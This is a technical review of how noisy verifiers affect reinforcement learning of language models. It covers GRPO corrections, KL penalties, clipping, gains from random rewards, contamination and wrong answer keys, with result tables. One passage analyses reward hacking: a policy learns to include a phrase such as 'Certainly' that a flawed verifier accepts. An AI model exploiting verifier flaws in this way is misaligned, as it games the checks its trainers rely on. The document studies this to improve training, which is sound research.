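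A designer can estimate the false negative rate during training by having a second verifier recheck some rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers the rule checker rejected. On MATH-500, the rule checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, giving a J of about 0.90. A model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, giving a J of about 0.50. The forward correction suits the rule checker because false negatives are its only measured error.

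Gupta and Joshi report that, with real verifiers, the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points over the plain rule reward. The gain was larger when they made the false negatives depend on the answer's format. In that test, the forward correction reached 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. Noise could also damage abilities outside the training task. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 when the model trained on uncorrected rewards.

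### What a correction changes in GRPO

GRPO cancels the backward correction if the training software applies the correction to the rewards before normalising them. Subtracting the group's mean removes the FPR term, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1/J, so the advantages are identical to those without the correction. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Noise-corrected GRPO* and offer two ways around it.

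One method uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the corrected advantage is (r − m)/J. The other divides by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards. To get this estimate, the algorithm computes the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracts the amount that verifier error is expected to add. Both methods need both error rates, and the second method is unreliable in small groups. With the example verifier and one accepted answer in a group of five, the estimated variance is −0.08. The researchers replace negative estimates with a small positive number.

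The main experiment used Dr. GRPO to train two small models on the GSM8K word problems, with correct verdicts reversed at random. Each run lasted ten passes through the data, with five answers per question, a KL penalty and no clipping of changes in the policy's probabilities. An error-free checker then scored the models on the test questions. The table gives the final accuracy in percent.

| J | FPR | FNR | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
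|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 74.33 | – | 65.69 | – |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 71.11 | 71.78 | 60.11 | 70.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 69.40 | 71.17 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 65.92 | 70.58 | 52.99 | 68.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 62.21 | 68.31 | 50.18 | 54.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 48.38 | 56.34 | 34.98 | 38.53 |

Without the correction, accuracy fell steadily as J fell, by up to 30.7 points, and the correction helped in every case. On harder mathematics problems, the effect of noise depended heavily on the model. At J = 0.3, Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 points, while Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2.

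It is less clear why the correction helped. In Dr. GRPO, it multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1/J, whether the verdict was correct or not. The optimiser in these runs, AdamW, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor. But the correction does not multiply the KL penalty, so its main effect should be to weaken that penalty relative to the reward, as if the researchers had multiplied the penalty's strength by J. At J = 0.1, that would mean cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001.

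This fits their theory, in which noise combined with a fixed KL penalty makes training settle at a lower accuracy. The correction restores the balance between reward and penalty that a perfect verifier would give. The theory also implies that an uncorrected run with a weaker penalty should do about as well, but the paper does not include one. Three corrected Llama runs beat the error-free run, by up to 5.4 points, which removing noise cannot explain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation, but the gains could also be random variation, since each result comes from a single run.

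Their figures show how large that variation may be. For standard GRPO, they compare uncorrected training with a version that corrects the rewards but still divides by the standard deviation. By their argument, the two should be equivalent. But when the reward model Llama3.1-8B-ORM supplied the reward, the uncorrected run reached 76.47% and the other reached 72.82%. The researchers take this as evidence that correcting the rewards alone does harm. Unless their software treats the two versions differently in some other way, it is better evidence that identical methods can finish more than three points apart. The full correction reached 79.12%, which is 2.65 points above the uncorrected run.

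Part of the loss from noise may also come from leaving out clipping. In a shorter test on Llama-3.2-1B at J = 0.7, ordinary PPO-style clipping raised accuracy without the correction from 51.30% to 56.95%. The correction alone reached 58.01%, and combining it with clipping reached 60.95%.

El Mansouri and colleagues also used real reward models, treating a positive score as an acceptance and any other score as a rejection. With Dr. GRPO, correcting for the estimated error rates added 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for the other.

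In these runs, a reward model with a higher J could still train a less accurate model. AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, so its J was about 0.59. Llama3.1-8B-ORM accepted 21.6% and rejected 32.4%, for a J of about 0.46. Yet the models trained with AceMath were less accurate in all three comparisons, with and without correction. The largest gap, before correction, was for Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 52.5% when trained with AceMath and 64.0% when trained with Llama3.1-8B-ORM.

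The cause may be how the researchers measured the error rates. They set aside 20% of the training questions and made wrong answers by altering numbers in correct solutions. Altered numbers may be easier or harder for a reward model to detect than a policy's own mistakes, so the measured J may differ from the J that applied in training.

Measuring J precisely also takes more answers when J is small. According to a bound by El Mansouri and colleagues, about 3,500 right and 3,500 wrong answers are enough to estimate a J of 0.5 to within a tenth of its value with 95% confidence. For a J of 0.1, the bound rises to about 88,000 of each. Rad and colleagues advise estimating J early in training.

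The method of Xu and colleagues learns only from rejected answers. It requires nearly all of them to be wrong, but it does not need these rates. Sound unit tests meet that requirement, but answer checkers often do not. If a policy gets 80% of its answers right and a checker rejects 10.4% of those, then 29% of the answers it rejects are right, even if it rejects every wrong answer. Kearns and Li found more generally that, when labels contain errors, a learner that uses only positive or only negative examples tolerates less error than one that uses both.

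### Where the comparison with supervised learning fails

A supervised learner is given its examples, whereas a policy produces the answers that the verifier judges. This gives the policy one advantage. A network trained repeatedly on the same wrong labels can memorise them, but a policy writes new answers in each round and gets new verdicts, so random errors may cancel out over time.

The guarantees for supervised learning assume that the examples keep coming from the same source. Kearns and Li measure a rule's error on the same distributions that supplied the training examples, so a learner can get very rare examples wrong with little effect on its total error. Reinforcement learning undermines these guarantees because a rare kind of answer can become common if the verifier rewards it.

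Suppose a verifier's only mistake is to accept every answer that contains a certain phrase, like "Certainly" in the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, and 1% of a policy's wrong answers contain it. The verifier's FPR is 0.01 and its J is 0.99. This would be a minor flaw for a supervised learner with a fixed set of examples, but a policy can learn to use the phrase.

The backward correction does not help here. An accepted answer earns a corrected reward of (1 − 0.01)/0.99 = 1, whether it is right or merely contains the phrase. Measuring the FPR again later in training would change the reward for all accepted answers equally, so it still would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones that contain the phrase. The formula uses an error rate averaged over all wrong answers, but training can shift the policy toward the wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

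The malicious-error model captures some of this danger because its errors also fall where they do the most damage. But a policy is not trying to prevent learning, and many verifier errors give it nothing to exploit. On the other hand, Kearns and Li's adversary controls a fixed share of the examples, while the share of a policy's answers that exploit an error can change. Their limit of 4.8% for a 5% target is therefore not a safe error rate for a verifier.

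Any guarantee must assume something about how the errors arise. Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that any reinforcement learning agent can be misled without such an assumption. The corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on wrong answer keys even when given the true error rates, and that nobody has tested either correction against an exploitable false positive.

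## Whether random errors cost only time

Rad and colleagues' conclusion that random errors only delay learning assumes long, unconstrained training. In practice, runs end after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and many include a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point.

### Where a KL penalty stops training

Rad and colleagues add the KL penalty to their equation as a second term. If the reference model gives wrong answers with probability p₀, then

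dp/dt = −η (J / σ(p)) p²(1 − p)² − β p(1 − p) [log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀))]

where β is the strength of the penalty. The reward pushes the share of wrong answers, p, down, and the penalty pulls it back towards p₀. The pull grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The push fades as wrong answers become rare. Training settles where the two cancel:

log((1 − p) / p) − log((1 − p₀) / p₀) = (η/β) (J / σ(p)) p(1 − p)

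The left side measures how much the policy has improved on the reference model. The right side contains J but not the number of steps, so a verifier with a lower J leaves the policy less accurate no matter how long training lasts.

Suppose the reference model gets half of its answers right. The table gives the accuracy at which training settles for two values of η/β, the strength of the reward relative to the penalty.

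| J | FPR | FNR | Final accuracy, η/β = 10 | Final accuracy, η/β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 93% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 83% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 62% | 89% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

With the stronger penalty, a verifier with a J of 0.5 permanently lowers accuracy by ten points. Making the penalty ten times weaker reduces the drop to less than three points. When the penalty is very strong, the policy's gain over the reference model is roughly proportional to J/σ(p₀), so halving J roughly halves the gain.

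To close the gap, a designer therefore has to weaken the penalty or replace the reference model with a more recent version of the policy. Either step reduces the protection that the penalty provides when J is negative. In that case, the penalty makes accuracy settle somewhere between its starting value and zero, so the policy keeps some of its ability.

### What clipping changes

Clipping applies to each token (a word or part of a word) separately, often once its probability reaches 1.2 times its value at the start of the round. That starting value is updated every round, so clipping limits how fast a policy can change but not how far. A token with a probability of 2% can rise to about 2.4% in one round, but it could pass 50% after 18 rounds. The KL penalty has a lasting effect because it always measures the distance from the same reference model.

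Most updates are too small for clipping to matter. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that GRPO usually clips fewer than 1% of tokens. Clipping matters when an update is large enough to destabilise the model. The researchers trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B (a Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers) on random rewards without clipping. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then fell sharply when the gradients exploded at around step 150.

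Random errors make such instability more likely to matter, because they make the updates more variable and weaken the part of each update that favours right answers. This may be why clipping raised accuracy in the noisy run by El Mansouri and colleagues.

### Reversing the rewards for 40% of questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained models without a KL penalty and found that one of them tolerated a great deal of noise. They used PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems, with four answers per question, and reversed the rewards of all four answers for a random share of the questions. Reversing the rewards for 40% of questions gives an FPR and an FNR of 0.4, and so a J of 0.2.

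Qwen2.5-7B started at about 5% on MATH-500. It peaked at 75.85% with correct rewards and at 72.02%, about four points lower, when the rewards were reversed on 40% of questions. Both runs levelled off within about 150 steps. Training collapsed at 50%, where J is 0. Qwen2.5-3B also tolerated 40%, although it learned noticeably more slowly than the 7B model.

Llama-3.1-8B did far worse than the Qwen models. It was less accurate even with correct rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy dropped to zero when the researchers reversed the rewards for 30% of questions. J was still 0.4, so the equation predicts that the model would still learn, but more slowly. Lv and colleagues conclude that only models with strong reasoning ability tolerate this much noise.

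Using PPO may have made matters worse. When all four answers are wrong, reversing the rewards gives each of them a 1. GRPO would subtract the group's average, leaving nothing to reinforce, but PPO compares each reward with the one its second network predicted, so it can reinforce all four wrong answers. These updates should cancel out over many questions, but they add noise, and a model that is usually wrong gets more of them.

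Lv and colleagues suspected that wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, which would explain why rewarding them did so little harm to Qwen. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded 40 phrases common in the outputs of a well-trained model, such as "we know that". Each phrase that appeared added 0.025 to the reward, with a penalty for repetition. Qwen2.5-7B improved on its starting accuracy and peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500, nearly matching clean training and less than two points below the run with 40% of rewards reversed. Its accuracy later declined because it kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space, sometimes after it had already found the right answer.

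Errors from a real reward model did more harm to the same model. Lv and colleagues trained it on open-ended requests with reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate. Half of the responses in their data counted as good, so these accuracies correspond to a J of roughly 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. When GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses, the model trained with the best reward model beat the one trained with the middle one by a net 4 percentage points, and the one trained with the worst by about 25 points.

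The worst reward model thus clearly did damage, even though its J was higher than in the mathematics run with 40% of questions reversed. Its scores were also bunched more closely around 0.5, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its mistakes from the effect of smaller differences between its scores. A reward model's mistakes also depend on what a response contains, so they are not random in the way the equation requires.

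### Spending more computation

If errors only slow training, extra computation should make up for them. Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of answers per question. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters for one pass through GSM8K, with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and a clipping limit of 1.2. For each model, they tried every combination of FPR and FNR from 0 to 50%, in steps of 10 points, with 8, 16 or 32 answers per question. They ran each of these 108 settings once.

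More answers helped at all noise levels. For the larger model, each doubling added about 3.4 points of accuracy. But with the same number of answers, noisy verifiers still led to lower accuracy than a perfect verifier, and the researchers conclude that computation can't replace verifier quality.

The theory gives a reason to expect this. A larger group reduces sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size. But it barely changes the average push towards right answers, so it should barely move the point at which the KL penalty stops training.

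The evidence that the gap never closes is weaker. The researchers fitted an equation with separate terms for verifier error and the number of answers, which amounts to assuming that noise lowers the score by the same number of points at every group size. A supplementary test with equal false positive and false negative rates used between 4 and 64 answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with 30% errors and 64 answers than with no errors and 4 answers, and the smaller model did so even with 40% errors. Extra computation can therefore make up for noise when the comparison is with a clean run that used much less computation.

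The study also didn't test the number of steps, the kind of computation that matters most for the claim by Rad and colleagues. Noisy runs took considerably more steps to approach their final accuracy. Mitsuhashi and colleagues stopped after one pass because the training reward had levelled off in preliminary runs. A KL penalty would also produce this levelling off, so a persistent gap in this experiment doesn't refute a theory about training without such a penalty.

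Their finding that false negatives do more harm than false positives also needs caution. In the fitted equation for the larger model, a verifier with 20% errors in both directions gives an accuracy seven points higher than a perfect verifier does. The measured accuracies generally fell as errors increased, so this is probably an artefact of fitting a simple curve to results that change little at first and then drop steeply. In the fit for the smaller model, false positives do more harm than false negatives. A 50% false positive rate alone lowers final accuracy by 14 points, while a 50% false negative rate alone lowers it by 10. This would match the theory, in which false positives do more harm to a policy that is usually wrong.

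The controlled arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues provide better evidence that random errors only delay learning. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, random errors delayed learning in those experiments, although the OLMo model ended at a lower accuracy when the verifier rejected half of the right answers. Random errors can therefore slow learning without lowering final accuracy, but a fixed budget, a KL penalty or a weak starting model can turn the delay into a lasting loss of accuracy.

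### Models that improve on random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward carries no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. J is 0 under random rewards, so the gain must come from something the equation leaves out.

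Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping and to behaviour the model already had. Clipping allows a common token to gain more probability than a rare one. If the ratio of new to old probability is capped at 1.2, a token at 50% can rise by ten percentage points in one round, while a token at 2% can rise by only 0.4. This can make common behaviour more common even when rewards are random.

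One such behaviour in Qwen2.5-Math models is writing a program as part of the reasoning, without running it. During training on uninformative rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to more than 90%. If answers with code are more often right, accuracy rises too. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often failed to improve, which would make sense if they lacked a helpful habit for training to amplify.

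Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Turning clipping off often improved the model, and leaving it on could make the model worse. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment. Under random rewards, the unclipped part points in a different direction each time and averages out to zero, so a much smaller correction could still matter over hundreds of steps if it always pointed the same way. The gains in the experiment occurred without clipping, so clipping cannot explain them.

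Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of problems, and its continuation contained the right answer for 53.6%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest for 21.2% of problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%.

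Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the problems from the 2024 AIME but none from the 2025 AIME or from a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025. This is strong evidence that the older problems were in its training data.

Wu and colleagues tested random rewards on long arithmetic expressions, which they generated so that no model could have memorised them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when trained on these with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains from random rewards on MATH-500 are explained by contamination, meaning that test questions were in the model's training data.

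But long arithmetic also differs from competition mathematics in other ways. A habit that helps with a geometry problem may not help calculate a number to eleven decimal places. The experiment shows that random rewards do not teach arithmetic, but memorised answers may not account for the whole gain in competition mathematics.

Wu and colleagues also found a simpler cause for much of the improvement. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 when given only the question. Wrapping the question in the official chat template, the standard formatting that marks who is speaking, lowered the score by 21.6 points. Training could therefore produce a gain as large as the one from random rewards just by teaching the model to cope with the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*.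 They compare the starting scores in those papers with official ones and argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a better prompt.

Chen and colleagues favor the strength of the starting model as the explanation for the gains. R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved when trained on random rewards, with or without clipping, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way. On a harder training set of past AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B improved early in training.

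These comparisons show that contamination alone is not enough to produce gains, since the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model may have seen the test too. They leave open whether gains occur without contamination. Chen and colleagues acknowledge signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the base model and the teacher of the distilled Llama.

Their mathematical argument explains stability better than improvement. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are right. With a perfect verifier, each right answer scores 0.25 above the group's mean reward, for a total of 3. With random rewards, wrong verdicts reduce that total by an average of 12 × 4 / 16 = 3, so on average nothing pushes the model towards right answers. The total varies from group to group with a standard deviation of 0.87, compared with 1 when only eight answers are right. A stronger model should therefore train more smoothly on random rewards, but the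 calculation doesn't show why it would improve. The result is also the same for a model with only 4 right answers out of 16.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) attributes the effects of random rewards to the starting model and its prompts together. The researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 for 500 steps on sequences of random tokens, with random rewards. Its final accuracy differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In another test, they trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards, and one changed more than the other.

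On this account, the prompt brings out behaviour that the model learned earlier, and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it. The training questions do not have to be real or memorised for this to happen, although the model may still have memorised questions in the test that measures the gain. Clipping, contamination and formatting could all contribute in a particular experiment, and none of the explanations requires the reward to depend on whether an answer is correct.

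### How far to trust the tolerance figures

These findings matter for any claim that a verifier can make many mistakes with little loss, because if random rewards already produce most of the gain, an inaccurate verifier will look almost as good as a perfect one. Suppose a noisy verifier had raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 25 points in the setup of Shao and colleagues, which is 86% of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. Random rewards gave 21.4 points, so correct rewards added only 7.7 points more. The noisy verifier would have added 3.6 points more than random rewards, or 47% of that 7.7.

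The starting score similarly affects how much of the gain Lv and colleagues' noisy run appears to keep. Measured from a start of 5%, training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions kept about 95% of the clean gain. But Wu and colleagues measured between 66% and 68% for the same model without a chat template, and from that start the noisy run kept only a little over half of the clean gain. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different prompts, but it suggests that much of the climb from 5% came from learning how to present an answer. The 70.21% score from rewarding phrases also suggests this.

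In that experiment, the model trained with 40% of its rewards reversed must still have used the information that remained in them, because training collapsed when the rewards became fully random. The experiment can't support a general rule that RLVR tolerates 40% errors, because the model already knew much of the material and had partly memorised the test, and a Llama model failed under less noise.

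Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) challenges the even stronger claim that training on "100% incorrect" answers reduces performance by only 5%.

The programming experiment by Rad and colleagues is less open to this objection, because a verifier with a J of 0 raised the score by only 0.6 points. A verifier with a J of 0.7 produced 73% of the gain from an error-free verifier, and one with a J of 0.3 produced 40% or 23%, depending on the type of error. Within that fixed budget, the gain was roughly proportional to J.

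A tolerance figure is therefore hard to interpret without a control run on random rewards. Wu and colleagues also recommend testing on problems that the model can't have seen and, where possible, on several model families. With those controls, researchers can tell how much of a model's improvement came from the verifier's verdicts.

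## Errors shared by all answers to a question

Rad and colleagues' equation treats each verdict as an independent draw. But many real errors affect a whole group of answers, because the verifier checks every answer to a question using the same reference answer, tests and parsing code. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, so the damage depends on whether a shared error reverses those differences, erases them or leaves them intact.

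### Reversing a whole group

Suppose a verifier reverses its verdict on every answer in a group. Each reward r becomes 1 − r and the mean m becomes 1 − m, while the standard deviation s stays the same. The new advantage is

((1 − r) − (1 − m)) / s = −(r − m) / s = −A

Plesner and colleagues use this to work out the average effect of such errors. If the reversal happens with probability p, the group keeps its advantages A with probability 1 − p and gets −A with probability p. The average is

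(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

As long as p is below one half, the average update points in the same direction as the clean one but is scaled down by a factor of 1 − 2p. This factor equals J because the false positive and false negative rates are both p here.

In a group of eight answers, two of them right, a perfect verifier gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. If the verifier reverses every verdict in 10% of groups, right answers in those groups get −1.73 and wrong answers get +0.58. The average advantage of a right answer across all groups is then +1.39. If the verifier instead reverses each verdict independently with a probability of 10%, the average is almost the same, at +1.35, but 57% of groups contain at least one mistake, and each mistake changes how the answers rank against one another.

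When all the answers in a group are right, an error that reverses every reward leaves every advantage at zero, but independent errors make the rewards unequal. With a 10% rate of independent errors, a verifier rejects at least one answer in 81% of groups of 16 right answers. If it rejects only one, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87, though it is as good as the others. This noise grows as the policy improves, because more groups are entirely right.

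The algebra describes the raw update. Plesner and colleagues point out that clipping breaks the exact symmetry between A and −A, and that the Adam optimiser rescales updates by their recent size. A 20% smaller average update therefore doesn't necessarily make learning 20% slower.

### Four patterns of noise

Plesner and colleagues tested the effect of shared errors on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three unit tests each. They trained on 374 problems, sampled 16 programs per problem, used no KL penalty and evaluated on 90 other problems. A program's reward was the share of tests it passed. The results for each problem form a grid with a row for each program and a column for each test. The researchers reversed entries at random in four patterns: single entries, whole rows (every result for one program), whole columns (one test's results for every program) and the whole grid.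 The table gives the final validation scores at a noise rate of 10%, with the number of runs in brackets.

| What the noise reverses | GLM4 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 (3) | 0.884 (4) |
| Whole grid | 0.895 (3) | 0.883 (6) |
| Whole columns | 0.869 (1) | 0.881 (2) |
| Whole rows | 0.835 (1) | 0.863 (2) |
| Single entries | 0.864 (1) | 0.852 (2) |

For both models, errors shared by all the programs did less harm than errors that affected programs individually. Several of these scores come from a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction is consistent with the arithmetic. Reversing a column does especially little harm. If each program passes either all three tests or none, reversing one column changes the rewards from 1 and 0 to 2/3 and 1/3, and dividing by the standard deviation restores the original advantages. The ranking reverses only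 when at least two of the three columns are reversed, which happens 2.8% of the time.

The researchers then raised the rate of whole-grid reversals for Qwen3 8B, which had started at 0.487. Each score below is the average of two evaluations near the end of training.

| Share of groups reversed | J | Runs | Late score | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
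| 0 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.890 | – |
| 5% | 0.9 | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 15% | 0.7 | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

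The observed loss stays below one point up to a noise rate of 20%, but the interval at 20% extends to a loss of nearly three points. The intervals also reflect only variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, so results on new problems could differ by more. A smaller check on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gave a similar result. With one run for each setting, Qwen3 8B's score rose from 0.540 to 0.600 with clean rewards and to 0.603 when the verifier reversed 30% of groups.

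Summaries of the paper's original version, from April 2026, attribute firmer conclusions to it than the September revision draws. Xin cites it as showing that up to 15% noise lowers performance by less than two points, and Gupta and Joshi cite it for the advice to prioritize a verifier's precision. In the revision, Plesner and colleagues say that the results establish neither a tolerance threshold nor a general preference for precision over recall (the share of right answers that the verifier accepts).

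Their algebra explains why the experiment can't compare the two directions of error. To vary the false positive and false negative rates separately, they made two random decisions per group, one to reject everything right and one to accept everything wrong. When only one of these happens, all the rewards become equal and the group teaches nothing. When both happen, the group is upside down. With a false negative rate of a and a false positive rate of b, the advantages are

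- A with probability (1 − a)(1 − b)
- −A with probability ab
- 0 with probability a + b − 2ab

Swapping a and b changes none of these probabilities, so any difference between swapped settings must be due to chance, apart from small effects of formatting penalties. The observed differences therefore show how much single runs vary. The run with more false negatives peaked 1.8 points higher when the rates were 5% and 50%, but the run with more false positives peaked 2.6 points higher when they were 15% and 50%.

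Another feature of the set-up limits what the tolerance figures show. A response without a proper code block received −0.25, and the noise was never applied to this penalty, so every run had one error-free signal. The run with both error rates at 50% shows how much a model can improve with that signal. J was 0, yet the model peaked at 0.781, about 70% of the way from its starting score to the clean peak of 0.900. Many early responses ran out of space before producing a program, and learning to finish them was probably a large part of the gain. Plesner and colleagues say they can't separate improvements in formatting from improvements in programming.

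### Errors that return at every visit

These experiments drew new errors each time a problem came up. A run of 260 steps with 48 problems per step visits each of the 374 problems about 33 times. At a noise rate of 20%, the chance that a given problem has reversed rewards on most of its visits is below one in ten thousand. At 40%, it is about 12%, which may partly explain why scores drop there.

A wrong reference answer causes the same error every time training returns to the problem. With the misprinted key that lists 21 instead of 12, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts any answer of 21 throughout training. For that problem, J is 0 if the policy never answers 21 and negative if it sometimes does. A dataset with 10% wrong keys can still have an average J of almost 0.9, but longer training on the affected problems only entrenches the mistake. A wrong key rewards one particular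 wrong answer, whereas a reversed verdict rewards all wrong answers equally.

Rule-based checkers make recurring errors too. Xin translated the correlation of 0.53 between errors in a group into an effective number of independent answers. For a group of k answers and a correlation of ρ, the formula is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

For checker errors, eight answers thus carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.09 for those with trailing spaces, but 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and 0.69 for square roots. A larger Qwen model had a higher overall correlation, 0.66, but its data were incomplete and it ran at reduced numerical precision.

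A low effective number means that the group's average can't be relied on to smooth out errors. It is less informative about how training turns out. If a checker can't parse a square root and every right answer contains one, the whole group gets a reward of 0 and the question drops out of training. If some right answers use a decimal instead, training favours the decimal. Neither case reverses the ranking of right and wrong answers. In Xin's data, switching between four rule-based checkers changed the sign of any answer's advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. However, all four checkers used the same answer key, so the comparison could not reveal mistakes in the key.

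### Training on wrong answer keys

The claim that training on completely wrong answers is only 5% worse comes from an experiment in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the model's own mistakes as reference answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of these supposedly wrong answers by hand and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the comparison software had failed to recognise that two expressions were equal.

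Zhu and Kang therefore rebuilt the dataset. They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and a symbolic checker compared the supposedly wrong label with that list. GPT-5 then looked for matches that the checker had missed. The researchers read 100 of its verdicts, added the mistakes they found to its instructions, and repeated this until a fresh sample of 100 contained no mistakes. In total, 16.4% of the "wrong" labels were right, and removing them left 12,769 problems. The first sample of 20 had suggested a much higher share, so the filtering may have missed some, although finding no mistakes in the last 100 verdicts implies an error rate below about 3%.

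With truly wrong labels, the model finished 9.0 points below clean training on MATH-500, 10.0 below on AIME problems and 8.5 below on AMC, an easier competition. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box, so the loss was roughly everything that correct labels had added beyond teaching the format. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from an average of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, and Zhu and Kang found no harmless level.

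The training reward did not reveal the problem. It was on average 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones, because the wrong labels were answers that the model already tended to give. The trained model did better than the untrained one with one attempt per problem, but with several attempts it did worse, by up to 6.1 points.

Changing the algorithm did not make up for the wrong labels. With half of the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to standard GRPO, including the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, which they supplied with the true error rates. All five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training, and none was consistently better than standard GRPO. At a false negative rate of 50%, the forward correction gives accepted answers a weight of +0.5 and rejected ones −0.5. The error rates don't identify which problems are mislabelled, so on those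 problems the right answers always get the negative weight.

The same researchers also studied human mistakes in training data. They found errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs English questions with database queries. All five models, which ranged from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. The forward correction again gave no consistent benefit.

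Zhu and Kang object that Lv and colleagues' random reversals model RLVR poorly because its checker is usually deterministic. The two sets of results are compatible, since random reversals can cancel out over repeated visits to a question, while errors from a wrong answer key can't. But only the wrong key resembles a person's mistake in a dataset.

### Wrong labels that the policy can reproduce

A wrong answer key gives a reward only if the policy produces the same wrong answer. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), Yang, Zhu and colleagues call a wrong label inactive if the policy can't produce it. Every answer then gets a reward of 0, and the question contributes nothing to training. If the policy can produce the wrong label, they call it active, and training reinforces the mistake.

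The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong labels. Inactive labels were strings the model was unlikely to write, and active labels were wrong answers it had just given. The table shows the average score on six mathematics tests. The untrained model scored 24.8.

| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
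| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

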